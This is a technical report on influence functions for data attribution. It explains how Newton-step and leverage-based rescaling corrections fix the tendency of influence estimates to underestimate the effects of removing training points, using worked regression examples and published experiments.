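# Newton-Step and Rescaling Corrections to Influence Functions

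## Leave-out effects and the influence-function estimate

An influence function predicts, without retraining, how a model would change if some of its training data had been left out. Statisticians developed the idea around 1970 to measure how much an estimate depends on single observations. It is now a standard tool of data attribution, which traces a machine learning model's behavior to its training data. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) lists cross-validation, data valuation, privacy and machine unlearning (making a model forget some of its data) among the applications.

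The influence-function estimate takes little compute because it uses a linear approximation of how the model depends on its training data. As a result, it often gets the direction of a change right but underestimates its size. Researchers have proposed several corrections, including the Newton step and various ways of rescaling the influence. Each accounts for some of the change in the training loss's curvature when points are removed, which the linear approximation ignores.

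### Removing points and retraining

Training here means minimizing a sum. Each training point i contributes a loss ℓ_i(θ), a number that measures how badly a model with parameters θ fits that point, and the trained parameters θ̂ minimize the total

L(θ) = ℓ_1(θ) + … + ℓ_n(θ).

Removing a set T of k points and retraining on the rest moves the minimum to new parameters θ̂_T. The difference θ̂_T − θ̂ is the leave-out effect of T on the parameters.

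Most users care about one number computed from the parameters, given by an evaluation function f. The leave-out effect on it is f(θ̂_T) − f(θ̂). Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, use three choices of f: the model's prediction at a test point, the loss at a test point, and the "self-loss", or loss on the removed points themselves. For questions in economics, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, take f to be a regression coefficient, or the end of its confidence interval nearest zero, and ask whether dropping a few observations would overturn a published finding.

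Retraining gives the exact answer for any one set, but it is impractical when there are many sets to try. Broderick and colleagues calculate that with 400 observations and an analysis that runs in one second, checking every way of dropping four observations takes more than a billion runs and over 33 years.

A small example shows what an approximation has to reproduce. We fit a line through the origin, y = θx, by least squares to fourteen points, two at (x = 3, y = 6) and twelve at (x = 1, y = 1). The loss of each point is half its squared error, ½(y_i − θx_i)². The best slope is the sum of the products x_i·y_i divided by the sum of the squares x_i², which is 48/30 = 1.6. Without the two points at (3, 6), it is 12/12 = 1.0. The leave-out effect of the pair on the slope is 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.60.

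### Differentiating the optimality condition

The derivation starts by giving every point a weight w_i, so that removal becomes a change of weight from 1 to 0. Let θ̂(w) minimize the weighted loss. At a minimum the gradient vanishes:

Σ_j w_j ∇ℓ_j(θ̂(w)) = 0.

This equation holds for every choice of weights near 1, so its derivative with respect to w_i must vanish as well. The weight w_i enters in two places, once directly as a multiplier and once through θ̂(w), and differentiating gives

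∇ℓ_i(θ̂(w)) + [Σ_j w_j ∇²ℓ_j(θ̂(w))] · ∂θ̂/∂w_i = 0.

Now set all weights to 1. The first term becomes g_i, the gradient of point i's loss at the trained parameters. The bracket becomes H, the Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss and describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Solving gives ∂θ̂/∂w_i = −H⁻¹g_i. Removal lowers the weight by one whole unit, which flips the sign, and the influence function of point i is

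IF_i = H⁻¹g_i.

The argument requires twice-differentiable losses and an invertible Hessian. A strictly convex loss with positive curvature at its minimum meets the second condition.

Both factors have a plain reading. The gradient g_i is large when the model fits point i badly and a change in the parameters would help. The inverse Hessian, in the reading of Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, measures the "resistance" of the other training points: where the data vary little, the loss is flat, and the same gradient moves the parameters further. For a line through the origin the formula reduces to −x_i·r_i divided by the sum of squares, where r_i = y_i − θ̂x_i is the residual. An influential point thus needs a large x and a large residual together, as Broderick and colleagues observe. In the fourteen-point example:

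| | Each large point (3, 6) | Each small point (1, 1) | Sum over all fourteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual r_i | 1.2 | −0.6 | |
| Gradient g_i | −3.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Second derivative x_i² | 9 | 1 | 30 |
| Influence on the slope, IF_i | −0.12 | +0.02 | 0 |

Authors use different signs and factors of n, which causes a lot of confusion. Statisticians usually define influence as the effect of adding weight, which reverses every sign in the last row. Koh and Liang do the same, but they also average the loss over the n points instead of summing it as the formula above does, so their Hessian is H/n and their influence is −(H/n)⁻¹g_i. Removing a point then means adding weight −1/n, and multiplying their influence by this weight gives H⁻¹g_i again. This report follows *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) in summing the loss and using the sign for removal.

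A similar decision is whether removing points also removes part of the regularization penalty on large parameters. Koh and colleagues keep the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² separate from the individual losses, so removing points doesn't change it, and it adds λ to each diagonal entry of the Hessian. Koh and Liang include it in the individual losses, so removing a point also removes its share of the penalty.

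### One inversion, every set

For a set T, the influence estimate lowers all k weights together along the same straight line:

θ̂_T ≈ θ̂ + H⁻¹ Σ_{i∈T} g_i = θ̂ + Σ_{i∈T} IF_i.

The set T appears only in the sum of gradients. H is computed from the full training set and stays the same whichever points are removed, so one inversion and n gradients are enough to estimate the effect of removing any set. A single evaluation function f requires even less computation. The estimated effect of point i on f is ∇f(θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹g_i, so once s = H⁻¹∇f(θ̂) is computed, each point requires only one inner product, s·g_i.

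The second equality is additivity, meaning that the predicted effect of a set is the sum of the predicted effects of its members. Finding the k points whose removal is predicted to raise f the most therefore doesn't require a search over sets. It only requires computing n scores, sorting them and taking the k highest, or fewer if fewer than k are positive. Broderick and colleagues replace their billion runs with one fit, n quick calculations and a sort. In the example, the estimate correctly picks the two large points as the pair whose removal lowers the slope most, but the linear approximation is not guaranteed to pick the most influential set in every case.

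Additivity holds for the parameters, but it generally holds for an evaluation function f only if one replaces f by its linear approximation at θ̂. For example, the loss at a test point (1, 1) is 0.18 at the trained slope, with derivative 0.6. The linearized estimate of the change in this loss is 0.6 × (−0.12) = −0.072 for removing either large point and −0.144 for removing both. Putting the predicted slopes, 1.48 and 1.36, into the loss itself gives a drop of 0.0648 for one point and 0.1152 for both, which is less than double.

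The estimated effect on self-loss is not additive even after linearizing, because the function changes with the set. Its gradient is the summed gradient of the removed points, so the estimate is a square, g_TᵀH⁻¹g_T with g_T = Σ_{i∈T} g_i. One large point gives 3.6²/30 = 0.432, and the pair gives 7.2²/30 = 1.728, four times as much. Self-loss matters in practice because its average over sets of size k is the extra loss that leave-k-out cross-validation measures. Koh and colleagues note that it requires a separate calculation for each set.

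The real leave-out effects do not add up either. Refitting without one of the large points gives a slope of 30/21, a change of about −0.17. Twice that is −0.34, well short of the −0.60 for removing both, because one copy alone keeps the slope almost as high as two do. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in least squares, removing all of a set of identical copies always has a larger effect than the sum of the single removals, and that the ratio between the two has no upper bound.

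### Origins

The idea of slightly reducing an observation's weight comes from Jaeckel's (1972) Bell Laboratories memorandum, *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*. The ordinary jackknife omits each observation in turn, recomputes the estimate and uses the spread of the results to gauge its variance and bias. Jaeckel treated omission as a weight of zero, then instead reduced the weight only slightly and took the limit as the reduction approached zero. For an estimate that solves an equation of the form Σ w_i h(X_i, θ) = 0, he differentiated much as above and obtained the one-parameter version of the same formula. He also proved that the derivatives, weighted by the data, sum to zero, which is why the last column of the table sums to zero.

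Jaeckel credited the name "influence curve" to Frank Hampel's 1968 dissertation. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) treated the curve as the first derivative of an estimator and used it to study local robustness, which is how an estimator responds to small changes in the distribution of the data. Both men were more interested in the general properties of estimators than in individual data points.

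*Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) measures how far the least-squares coefficients move when one observation is deleted, and shows that a single regression on the full data gives the exact answer for all n deletions. On employment data for 1947 to 1962, the measure was largest for 1951, a year with neither the largest standardized residual nor the most extreme explanatory variables. Cook's formula is exact where an influence function is approximate, so the correction for deleting one point in least squares has existed for nearly as long as the influence-function estimate.

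Koh and Liang brought influence functions into wide use in machine learning. Their main practical contribution was a way to compute products with H⁻¹ without forming the matrix. They checked the estimate on a logistic regression that classifies images of handwritten digits, with 55,000 training images and 7,840 parameters. For the 500 training images with the largest predicted effect on the loss at one test image, they removed one image at a time and retrained the model. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues, 2019) applied the same linear approximation to cross-validation and the bootstrap, which otherwise require refitting a model many times.

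### Curvature that leaves with the points

One image in 55,000 barely changes the shape of the training loss, and the same is true of one household in a large survey. Broderick and colleagues reanalyzed a Mexican microcredit trial with about 16,500 households, in which the estimated effect of credit on business profit was −4.55 dollars per two weeks. The influence scores predicted that removing one particular household would raise the estimate by 4.95, to 0.40, and refitting without that household gave 0.4.

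The estimate does much worse in the fourteen-point example. The two large points have an influence of −0.12 each, so the predicted change is −0.24, but the true change is −0.60. Koh and colleagues found a similar shortfall for most of the groups they removed from real data sets.

The source of the error shows up if the two points leave gradually. Remove a fraction t of each, and the slope is

θ̂(t) = (48 − 36t) / (30 − 18t).

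The slope's rate of change is −216/(30 − 18t)². The denominator is the square of the remaining curvature, which falls from 30 to 12 as the points are removed. The rate is −0.24 at t = 0, and the influence estimate uses that rate from t = 0 to t = 1. But the slope falls faster as the remaining loss flattens, and the rate reaches −1.5 at t = 1.

The gradients of the two removed points sum to −7.2. Dividing this sum by the full curvature of 30 gives the predicted −0.24, while dividing it by the retained points' curvature of 12 gives the exact answer, −0.60. In least squares, this difference in curvature accounts for the whole error, because the second derivatives do not depend on θ. Under other losses, the curvature also changes as the parameters move, which adds further error.

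The influence-function estimate is also too small when the twelve small points are removed and the large ones kept. Since all fourteen influences sum to zero, the predicted change is +0.24, the opposite of the prediction for the large pair. The true change is +0.40 (the slope rises to 36/18 = 2.0). Removing the small points removes only 12 of the 30 units of curvature, so the shortfall is milder than for the large pair. Removing even a single point reduces the curvature somewhat. Hu and colleagues point out that, contrary to a common belief, influence functions therefore also underestimate the effect of single removals in linear regression, by an amount that depends on the point's leverage, which is its share of the curvature.

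Koh and Liang's derivation includes the missing term until its last step. They add a weight ε to one point's loss and first obtain a parameter change that contains the inverse of ∇²R + ε∇²ℓ_i, where R is the average loss. At ε = −1/n, the value for removal, that sum is the summed Hessian of the retained points' losses divided by n. They then keep only terms of first order in ε, which drops ε∇²ℓ_i. This introduces no error for an infinitesimal ε, but when the same first-order formula is used to estimate the full removal of the two large points, it misses 0.36 of a change of 0.60.

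## The Newton step for a removed set

The influence-function estimate divides the removed points' gradients by the curvature of the whole training set. In the fourteen-point example, the correct divisor was the curvature of the remaining points. The Newton step uses that divisor for any model with a twice-differentiable loss.

Newton's method minimizes a function by replacing it, near the current point, with a quadratic that has the same value, gradient and second derivatives, and then jumping to the minimum of the quadratic. To estimate a leave-out effect, we apply the method once to the loss of the retained points,

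L_T(θ) = L(θ) − Σ_{i∈T} ℓ_i(θ),

starting from the trained parameters θ̂. The gradient of L vanishes at θ̂, so the gradient of L_T there is −g_T, where g_T is the sum of the removed points' gradients. The Hessian of L_T is H − H_T, where H_T is the sum of the removed points' second-derivative matrices. For a change Δ in the parameters, the quadratic is

L_T(θ̂ + Δ) ≈ L_T(θ̂) − g_TᵀΔ + ½ Δᵀ(H − H_T)Δ.

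Its derivative is zero where (H − H_T)Δ = g_T, which gives the Newton-step estimate

θ̂_T ≈ θ̂ + (H − H_T)⁻¹ g_T.

The influence-function estimate is H⁻¹g_T, which differs from the Newton step only in leaving out the term −H_T from the matrix being inverted. A regularization penalty kept separate from the individual losses contributes to H but not to H_T.

In the example, the Newton step is −7.2/12 = −0.60 for removing the two large points and 7.2/18 = +0.40 for removing the twelve small ones. Both are exact because squared error is quadratic, so the quadratic in the derivation equals the retained loss and one step reaches its minimum. The same holds for any quadratic loss, with or without a quadratic penalty.

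With other losses, the second derivatives change as the parameters move, and a single step misses this. Logistic regression, which models the probability that a label is 1 as ŷ = 1/(1 + e^(−θᵀx)), is the usual test case. Suppose that ten points have five labels of 1 and five of 0, and that the model has only a constant term θ. The fit is θ̂ = 0, each point supplies ŷ(1 − ŷ) = 0.25 of curvature, and H = 2.5. Now remove some of the points labeled 1, each of which has gradient −0.5:

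| Points removed | Influence function | Newton step | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.40 | −0.50 | −0.51 |
| 4 | −0.80 | −1.33 | −1.61 |

The Newton step corrects most of the influence function's error, but its own error grows with the size of the removed set. A second step, using the Hessian at the new parameters, brings the first row to −0.5108, which matches retraining to four decimals. Rubinstein and Hopkins point out that repeated Newton steps often reach the exact answer when the loss is convex, so the first step's error comes from the Hessian changing as the parameters move.

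### Two uses of the name

The literature uses "Newton step" for both estimates. Koh and Liang describe the influence function as the result of "a single Newton step" on a quadratic approximation to the training loss. Their quadratic has the full-data Hessian, so their step combines the gradient after removal with the curvature before removal. In the example, it gives −0.24. Rubinstein and Hopkins carefully distinguish the two estimates but still list Koh and Liang's paper among recent work on the Newton step.

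The word "influence" is also ambiguous. *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (2025) uses "Newton-step influence" for a step that updates the Hessian, although it adds a point instead of removing one, so the Hessian gains a term. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, compute both the influence function and the Newton step to find training points that are exposed to privacy attacks. They use "influence function" only with the full-data Hessian and "Newton step" only for a step on the leave-one-out loss, which is the usage here. If a paper's wording is unclear, the reader can check whether the matrix it inverts still includes the removed points' second derivatives.

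### The formula for generalized linear models

In a generalized linear model, such as linear, logistic or Poisson regression, the parameters affect a point's loss only through its linear prediction x_iᵀθ. Let s_i and b_i be the first and second derivatives of point i's loss with respect to that prediction, both at θ̂. The point's gradient is s_i·x_i and its second-derivative matrix is b_i·x_i·x_iᵀ. For half the squared error, s_i is minus the residual and b_i = 1. For logistic regression, s_i = ŷ_i − y_i and b_i = ŷ_i(1 − ŷ_i).

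For a removed set of k points, let the k rows of X_T be their features, let s be the vector of their first derivatives (not the s = H⁻¹∇f used earlier), and let B_T be the diagonal matrix of their curvature weights b_i. The sums become g_T = X_Tᵀs and H_T = X_TᵀB_TX_T. Define also the k × k matrix K = X_TH⁻¹X_Tᵀ. Multiplying out shows that

(H − X_TᵀB_TX_T) H⁻¹X_Tᵀ = X_Tᵀ − X_TᵀB_TK = X_Tᵀ(I − B_TK).

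Multiplying by the inverse of H − H_T on the left and the inverse of I − B_TK on the right gives (H − H_T)⁻¹X_Tᵀ = H⁻¹X_Tᵀ(I − B_TK)⁻¹. The Newton step is therefore

Δ = H⁻¹X_Tᵀ (I − B_TK)⁻¹ s.

This is a form of the Woodbury identity, a standard rule for updating an inverse. It lets us compute the step for each set by solving a k × k system, using only the full-data inverse H⁻¹. For least squares, where B_T is the identity and the Newton step is exact, it reduces to the closed form that Hu and colleagues derive for the effect of removing a set. For a single point, the middle factor is 1/(1 − b_i·x_iᵀH⁻¹x_i). *Accelerating Conformal Prediction via Approximate Leave-One-Out* (2026) uses this one-point version and includes the curvature of the penalty in H.

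To interpret the middle factor, let u = (I − B_TK)⁻¹s. Rearranging gives u = s + B_TKu, where Ku is how much the step changes the removed points' linear predictions. So s holds the removed points' loss derivatives before the step, and u holds them after it, to first order. The Newton step is thus the influence-function estimate with u in place of s, so it uses the model's errors on the removed points after their removal. In the fourteen-point example, each large point has s_i = −1.2 while it is in the training set. Once both are removed, the line has slope 1.0 and misses each by 3, so u_i = −3. Replacing s with u in the influence formula gives 2 × 3 × (−3)/30 = −0.60.

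*Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models* (2020) derives the least-squares version from a similar idea. Suppose we replaced the label of each of the k removed points with the retrained model's prediction for it. Fitting all n points would then return the retrained model, because that model fits the relabeled points perfectly and the others as well as possible. This condition gives k linear equations in the k unknown predictions. The paper extends the argument to weighted least squares with a ridge penalty, which covers a Newton step in a generalized linear model.

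### What each estimate keeps

The diagonal entries of B_TK are the leverages of the removed points, h_i = b_i·x_iᵀH⁻¹x_i. An off-diagonal entry, b_i·x_iᵀH⁻¹x_j, is large when points i and j lie in similar directions in which the training data are sparse, and zero when x_i and x_j are orthogonal under H⁻¹. The eigenvalues extend leverage from a single point to the set. Each is the share of the curvature in some direction that comes from the removed points. The eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1, and if one of them equals 1, the retained data leave some direction undetermined and the Newton step does not exist.

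The corrections to influence functions differ in how much of this matrix they keep. The influence function replaces B_TK with zero, so the middle factor becomes the identity. The rescaled influence function (RIF) keeps the diagonal and divides each s_i by 1 − h_i. A second-order expansion starts from the series

(I − B_TK)⁻¹ = I + B_TK + (B_TK)² + …

and stops after B_TK, which includes the interactions between pairs of points but only to first order. The Newton step keeps the whole inverse. The table shows the estimated change in slope for the two removals in the example.

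| Estimate | Middle factor | Two large points removed | Twelve small points removed | Additive in the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | I | −0.24 | +0.24 | Yes |
| RIF | Inverse of I − diagonal of B_TK | −0.34 | +0.25 | Yes |
| Second-order | I + B_TK | −0.38 | +0.34 | No |
| Newton step | (I − B_TK)⁻¹ | −0.60 | +0.40 | No |

Every entry of B_TK is 0.3 for the two large points and 1/30 for the twelve small ones. Each small point has so little leverage that rescaling hardly changes the estimate, yet together they supply 40 percent of the curvature, almost all of it in the off-diagonal entries. The second-order estimate does better here because it includes those entries. For one point with a leverage of 0.8, RIF does better because it gives the correct factor of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, while the truncated series gives 1.8.

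Hu and colleagues prove that for least squares, each additional term of the series adds exactly one order to the Taylor expansion, in the points' weight, of the effect of removing them. For other losses, the series does not fully match the Taylor expansion, because the second-order expansion also contains third derivatives of the loss, which the Newton step omits.

The last column shows the drawback of the more accurate estimates. In the last two rows, a point's contribution depends on which other points are removed with it, so no single list of scores works for every set.

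### Group removals on real data

Koh and colleagues tested how much the missing curvature matters in practice. They trained logistic regressions with a quadratic penalty, whose strength they chose by cross-validation. For MNIST, which has ten classes, they used softmax regression, the multiclass version of logistic regression.

| Data set | Task | Training points | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Predicting hospital readmission | 20,000 | 127 |
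| Enron | Detecting spam | 4,137 | 3,289 |
| Dogfish | Telling dogs from fish in images | 1,800 | 2,048 |
| MNIST | Recognizing handwritten digits | 55,000 | 784 |
| CDR | Finding chemicals said to cause diseases | 24,177 | 328 |

Removing a random group of points tends to leave the model nearly unchanged, so the researchers built groups meant to make the influence estimate as inaccurate as possible. Some groups shared a feature value, some came from clusters of similar features or similar gradients, and some came from a single class. Others consisted of points with strongly positive or strongly negative influence on the loss at one of six test points, three chosen at random and three with the highest loss. The researchers also included random groups for comparison. They built 1,700 groups per data set, each containing 0.25 to 25 percent of the training points, but somewhat fewer for MNIST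 because no digit makes up much more than a tenth of the images. They then retrained the model without each group and compared the actual change with the influence estimate.

The influence function's estimates were often far from the actual changes but ranked the groups well. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put items in the same order, was between 0.89 and 0.99 for test predictions, test losses and self-loss on every data set. The estimates generally had the right sign but were too small in size. They were not reliably too small for groups whose removal was predicted to lower the loss at a test point.

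Groups that arise naturally gave similar results. In the CDR data, the labels came from 28 rules, which a parser had built from people's written explanations of example classifications. Ranking these rules by influence gave the same order as ranking them by their effect on test loss. In MultiNLI, which has 392,702 sentence pairs, the groups were the contributions of individual crowdworkers, and the rank correlation was between 0.77 and 0.86 depending on the genre of text. These correlations are high enough to find the most important contributors, but clearly lower than those for the constructed groups.

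The researchers then computed the Newton step for the same groups on four of the data sets, omitting MNIST because of the computing time. Its estimates of the change in test prediction were close to the actual changes on Enron, Dogfish and CDR, even for groups where the influence function was far off. The errors were visibly larger on Diabetes. Because the change in test prediction is linear in the parameters, these errors suggest that the curvature changed as the parameters moved, as it did when four points were removed from the ten-point example.

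Rubinstein and Hopkins ran a similar comparison on five data sets of images, text and sound, removing between 0.1 and 5 percent of the points. The Newton step again followed the retraining results, while the influence function typically underestimated the effect of removal. The Dogfish and Enron data sets appear in both studies, so the second is only partly a test on new data. In both, however, the curvature of the removed points accounts for most of the influence function's error in logistic regression.

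### Splitting the error

Koh and colleagues use the Newton step as a halfway point between the influence estimate and the truth. For an evaluation function f, the error of the influence estimate is the sum of two gaps:

(actual effect − Newton estimate) + (Newton estimate − influence estimate).

The first gap depends only on third and higher derivatives of the training loss. It vanishes for quadratic losses, and in their experiments it was mostly small. The second gap contains the curvature that leaves with the removed points, and it has an explicit formula. Apart from a remainder involving third derivatives of f, it equals

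∇fᵀH^(−½) D(w) H^(−½)g_T + ½ Δᵀ(∇²f)Δ,

where Δ is the Newton step, ∇f and ∇²f are the gradient and Hessian of f at θ̂, and w is a list of zeros and ones marking which points are removed. The matrix in the first term is

D(w) = (I − H^(−½)H_TH^(−½))⁻¹ − I.

D(w) contains the same information as B_TK, but in parameter space instead of the space of removed points. If μ is a nonzero eigenvalue of B_TK, then μ/(1 − μ) is an eigenvalue of D(w), and all other eigenvalues of D(w) are zero. In the fourteen-point example, removing the large pair gives μ = 0.6 and D = 1.5. The influence estimate of −0.24 therefore misses 1.5 × (−0.24) = −0.36, which is the whole shortfall. If the removed points supply half the curvature in a direction, the influence function misses half the change in that direction, and if they supply 90 percent of the curvature, it misses 90 percent of the change.

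The second term comes from the curvature of f itself, and it explains the exception for test loss. A convex test loss curves upward, so this term is never negative. It therefore adds to a predicted rise in loss, which makes the underestimate worse, and counteracts a predicted fall. In the example, a test point at (1, 1.3) has a loss derivative of 0.3 at the trained slope of 1.6, and the influence function predicts that removing the large pair will lower its loss by 0.072. But the slope actually falls to 1.0, which moves the line from 0.3 above the test point to 0.3 below it, so the loss does not change.

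Evaluating f at the estimated parameters, instead of linearizing it, avoids part of this second error. Koh and colleagues found that this helped with test loss but did little for self-loss, for which they recommend the Newton step.

### Where underestimation is certain

For self-loss, both terms push in the same direction. Here f is the total loss on the removed points, so its gradient is g_T and its Hessian is H_T. The first term becomes the square of a vector weighted by D(w), and D(w) has no negative eigenvalues, so the term cannot be negative. Removing the large pair in the example shows how much the two terms can add:

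| | Change in self-loss |
|---|---|
| Influence estimate | 1.728 |
| Missing because curvature leaves with the points | 2.592 |
| Missing because the self-loss is itself curved | 3.240 |
| Actual effect | 7.560 |

Koh and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let λ be the strength of the penalty and σ the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian without the penalty. Up to the remainder from third derivatives, the Newton estimate of the change in self-loss is at least the influence estimate and at most

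1 + 3σ/(2λ) + σ²/(2λ²)

times as large. On a graph of influence against Newton estimates, all groups must therefore lie in a cone between two lines through the origin. The lower limit accounts for a bias that earlier researchers had observed without explaining, in which influence functions understate the extra loss measured by cross-validation.

The upper limit is much less informative. The penalty's curvature remains when points are removed, which keeps the eigenvalues of D(w) below σ/λ. Stronger penalties narrow the cone, and in the experiments rank correlations did generally rise with λ. But cross-validation selected penalties that were weak compared with σ, so the cone was very wide, while the actual groups lay along a thin curve inside it. The theorem is therefore consistent with the close correlation in the data but doesn't explain it.

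A second result covers the change in a test prediction when the removed set consists of c identical copies of one point. For models whose loss depends on the label times the linear prediction, such as logistic regression, the Newton estimate is

(influence estimate) / (1 − c·h),

where h is the leverage of one copy. This follows from the formula with B_TK. All entries of that matrix equal h, so multiplying a vector of identical loss derivatives by it simply multiplies them by c·h. The two large points each have leverage 0.3, and −0.24/(1 − 0.6) is again −0.60. The denominator is small when few retained points lie in the direction of the removed ones.

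In least squares, the same formula gives the exact error from treating copies as if they acted separately. Hu and colleagues show that removing all c copies has c(1 − h)/(1 − c·h) times the effect of removing one. For the large pair, this ratio is 3.5, whereas adding the separate effects gives 2. RIF gives the right value for each copy but misses this difference because it comes from the off-diagonal entries.

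### Wrong signs and wrong rankings

The influence estimate does not always underestimate the change in a test prediction, nor does it always rank removed sets well, because D(w) can stretch some directions much more than others. The Newton step then points in a different direction from the influence estimate, and for some test points the two give changes of opposite sign.

The influence function and the Newton step can predict changes of opposite sign even when only two points are removed. Suppose the points do not interact. The first has leverage 0.8 and an influence-function effect of −0.3 on some test prediction, and the second has leverage 0.1 and an effect of +0.4. The influence function adds these effects and predicts a rise of 0.1. The Newton step first divides each effect by one minus its leverage, which is 0.2 for the first point and 0.9 for the second, and predicts a fall of about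 1.06.

Koh and colleagues built a larger example from 120 synthetic points in 60 dimensions, half from each of two overlapping Gaussian classes. They computed both estimates for every pair of points, kept the 120 pairs whose estimates differed most in direction, and then solved for a test point that made the two sets of predictions as unrelated as possible. For some pairs, the two predictions had opposite signs. Because the researchers chose both the pairs and the test point to break the relationship, the result shows that failure is possible but not how often it happens. Like many practical settings, though, this one has few points per parameter and a weak penalty.

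Their other counterexample uses only groups made of copies of a single point, where the sign must be right. The dataset has four distinct points in two dimensions, one from each class on each axis, with several copies of each. Changing the points' distances from the origin changes how quickly 1 − c·h shrinks as copies are removed. The researchers made it shrink quickly on one axis and slowly on the other. The groups then fell on two separate lines, and one group could have a smaller influence than another but a larger Newton estimate.

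Koh and colleagues left open why influence ranked real groups so well. Rubinstein and Hopkins propose that in many data sets most points have similar leverage, so the correction divides every influence by nearly the same number, 1 − h_i. This changes the size of the estimates but not their order. Since 1/(1 − h_i) is always greater than 1, the uncorrected estimates are too small. Their data also include an exception that fits this explanation. In a classifier of cat and dog images with 9,600 training points and 2,048 features, the relationship between predicted and actual change differed greatly among groups chosen by different methods. Influence therefore ranked some groups in the wrong order, since a group with a larger estimate could have a smaller actual effect.

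## Rescaling one point's influence by its leverage

When only one point leaves the training set, the Newton step reduces to the influence function divided by a single number. In a generalized linear model, point i adds the term b_i·x_i·x_iᵀ to the Hessian. This matrix has rank one, meaning that it adds curvature in only one direction. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which is the one-point case of the Woodbury identity, gives the inverse after such a term is taken away:

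(H − b_i·x_i·x_iᵀ)⁻¹ = H⁻¹ + b_i·H⁻¹x_i·x_iᵀH⁻¹ / (1 − h_i), where h_i = b_i·x_iᵀH⁻¹x_i.

The Newton step multiplies this inverse by the point's gradient, g_i = s_i·x_i. The term H⁻¹ gives H⁻¹g_i, which is the influence IF_i. The other term contains the product b_i·x_iᵀH⁻¹x_i, which is h_i again, so it comes to IF_i·h_i/(1 − h_i). The sum is

IF_i·(1 + h_i/(1 − h_i)) = IF_i/(1 − h_i).

The correction therefore lengthens the influence without changing its direction. The leverage h_i is exactly the fraction of the Newton step that the influence function omits.

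For least squares, b_i = 1 and H = XᵀX, where the rows of X are the points' features. The leverage is x_iᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x_i, which depends on the features but not on the labels. In the fourteen-point example, each large point contributes 9 of the 30 units of curvature, so h = 0.3. Dividing its influence of −0.120 by 1 − h = 0.7 gives −0.171, which is exactly what refitting without it gives. Each small point has a leverage of only 1/30, so rescaling raises its influence from 0.0200 to 0.0207.

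For logistic regression, h_i = ŷ_i(1 − ŷ_i)·x_iᵀH⁻¹x_i, so leverage also depends on the predicted probability ŷ_i. The weight ŷ_i(1 − ŷ_i) is 0.25 when ŷ_i is 0.5 but about 0.01 when ŷ_i is 0.99. A point with extreme features can therefore have almost no leverage if its predicted probability is close to 0 or 1.

Suppose a logistic regression with a slope and no intercept is fit to one point at x = 3 with label 1 and fifteen points at x = 1, six with label 1 and nine with label 0. The fitted slope is θ̂ = 0, so every weight is 0.25 and H = 0.25 × (9 + 15) = 6. The point at x = 3 has gradient −1.5 and leverage 2.25/6 = 0.375. The influence estimate of the change in slope from removing this point is −1.5/6 = −0.25, and the rescaled estimate is −0.25/(1 − 0.375) = −0.40. Retraining without the point gives a slope of ln(6/9) ≈ −0.405.

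Rescaling does much worse when removing a point changes the parameters a lot. Suppose eight points lie at x = 1, seven labeled 1, and five lie at x = 2, four labeled 1. The fit is θ̂ = ln 3, about 1.10, and the model gives the one point at x = 2 labeled 0 a 90 percent probability of being a 1. That point's gradient is large, but its leverage is only 0.11.

| Point removed | Leverage | Influence function | Rescaled | Retraining |
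|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 3, label 1 | 0.375 | −0.25 | −0.40 | −0.405 |
| x = 2, label 0 | 0.109 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.99 |

In the second row, the slope rises so far that the curvature of the remaining points falls, and no correction computed at θ̂ with second derivatives alone can account for this change. Breheny likewise warns in lecture notes on regression that one-step approximations are usually good but may be quite different from the true value when one point has a very large influence.

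### How large the correction is

Without regularization, the leverages of all n points add up to the number of parameters. Each leverage is the trace of H⁻¹ times the point's own Hessian term, and those terms add up to H, so

h_1 + … + h_n = trace(H⁻¹H) = d.

The fourteen leverages in the running example sum to 2 × 0.3 + 12 × 1/30 = 1, and the model has one parameter. The average leverage is therefore d/n, which gives a quick estimate of how much the correction matters. For n = 1,000:

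| Parameters d | Average leverage | Correction factor at the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

With ten parameters, the correction is small unless a point has unusually high leverage. With 500, the influence function typically misses half of the one-step effect of removing a single point, even though there are twice as many points as parameters. The mean correction factor is at least as large as the one in the table, because 1/(1 − h) rises faster as h grows, so high-leverage points raise the mean more than low-leverage points lower it.

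An L2 penalty shrinks the correction, because it adds curvature λ in every direction that no point takes with it. If the unpenalized Hessian has eigenvalues σ_1, …, σ_d, the leverages sum to

σ_1/(σ_1 + λ) + … + σ_d/(σ_d + λ),

which statisticians call the effective degrees of freedom. Suppose that all 500 eigenvalues in the last row equal λ. The sum falls to 250, the average leverage to 0.25 and the factor to 1.33. If λ is nine times as large as the eigenvalues, the factor is about 1.05. Real eigenvalues are rarely equal, and the penalty removes most of the leverage in directions where the data vary little, which is where single points would otherwise have the most.

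Rubinstein and Hopkins checked this on the Dogfish images, which have more features than training points. They varied λ and compared the estimated changes in self-loss with those from retraining. The rescaled version was accurate at every λ they tried, while the influence function was accurate only under strong regularization, where the two agreed.

Under Koh and Liang's convention, each point carries a share of the penalty, so removing a point also subtracts λ/n from every diagonal entry of the Hessian. Because that change has full rank, dividing by 1 − h_i only approximates a Newton step, but the approximation is very good when λ/n is small.

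### When the correction changes the ranking

Rescaling swaps two points in the ranking only if the one with the smaller influence has enough extra leverage to make up the difference. When d/n is small, this requires either a near tie in influence or an outlier. When d/n is large, leverages can differ more, but they tend to be similar if the features all come from one well-behaved distribution.

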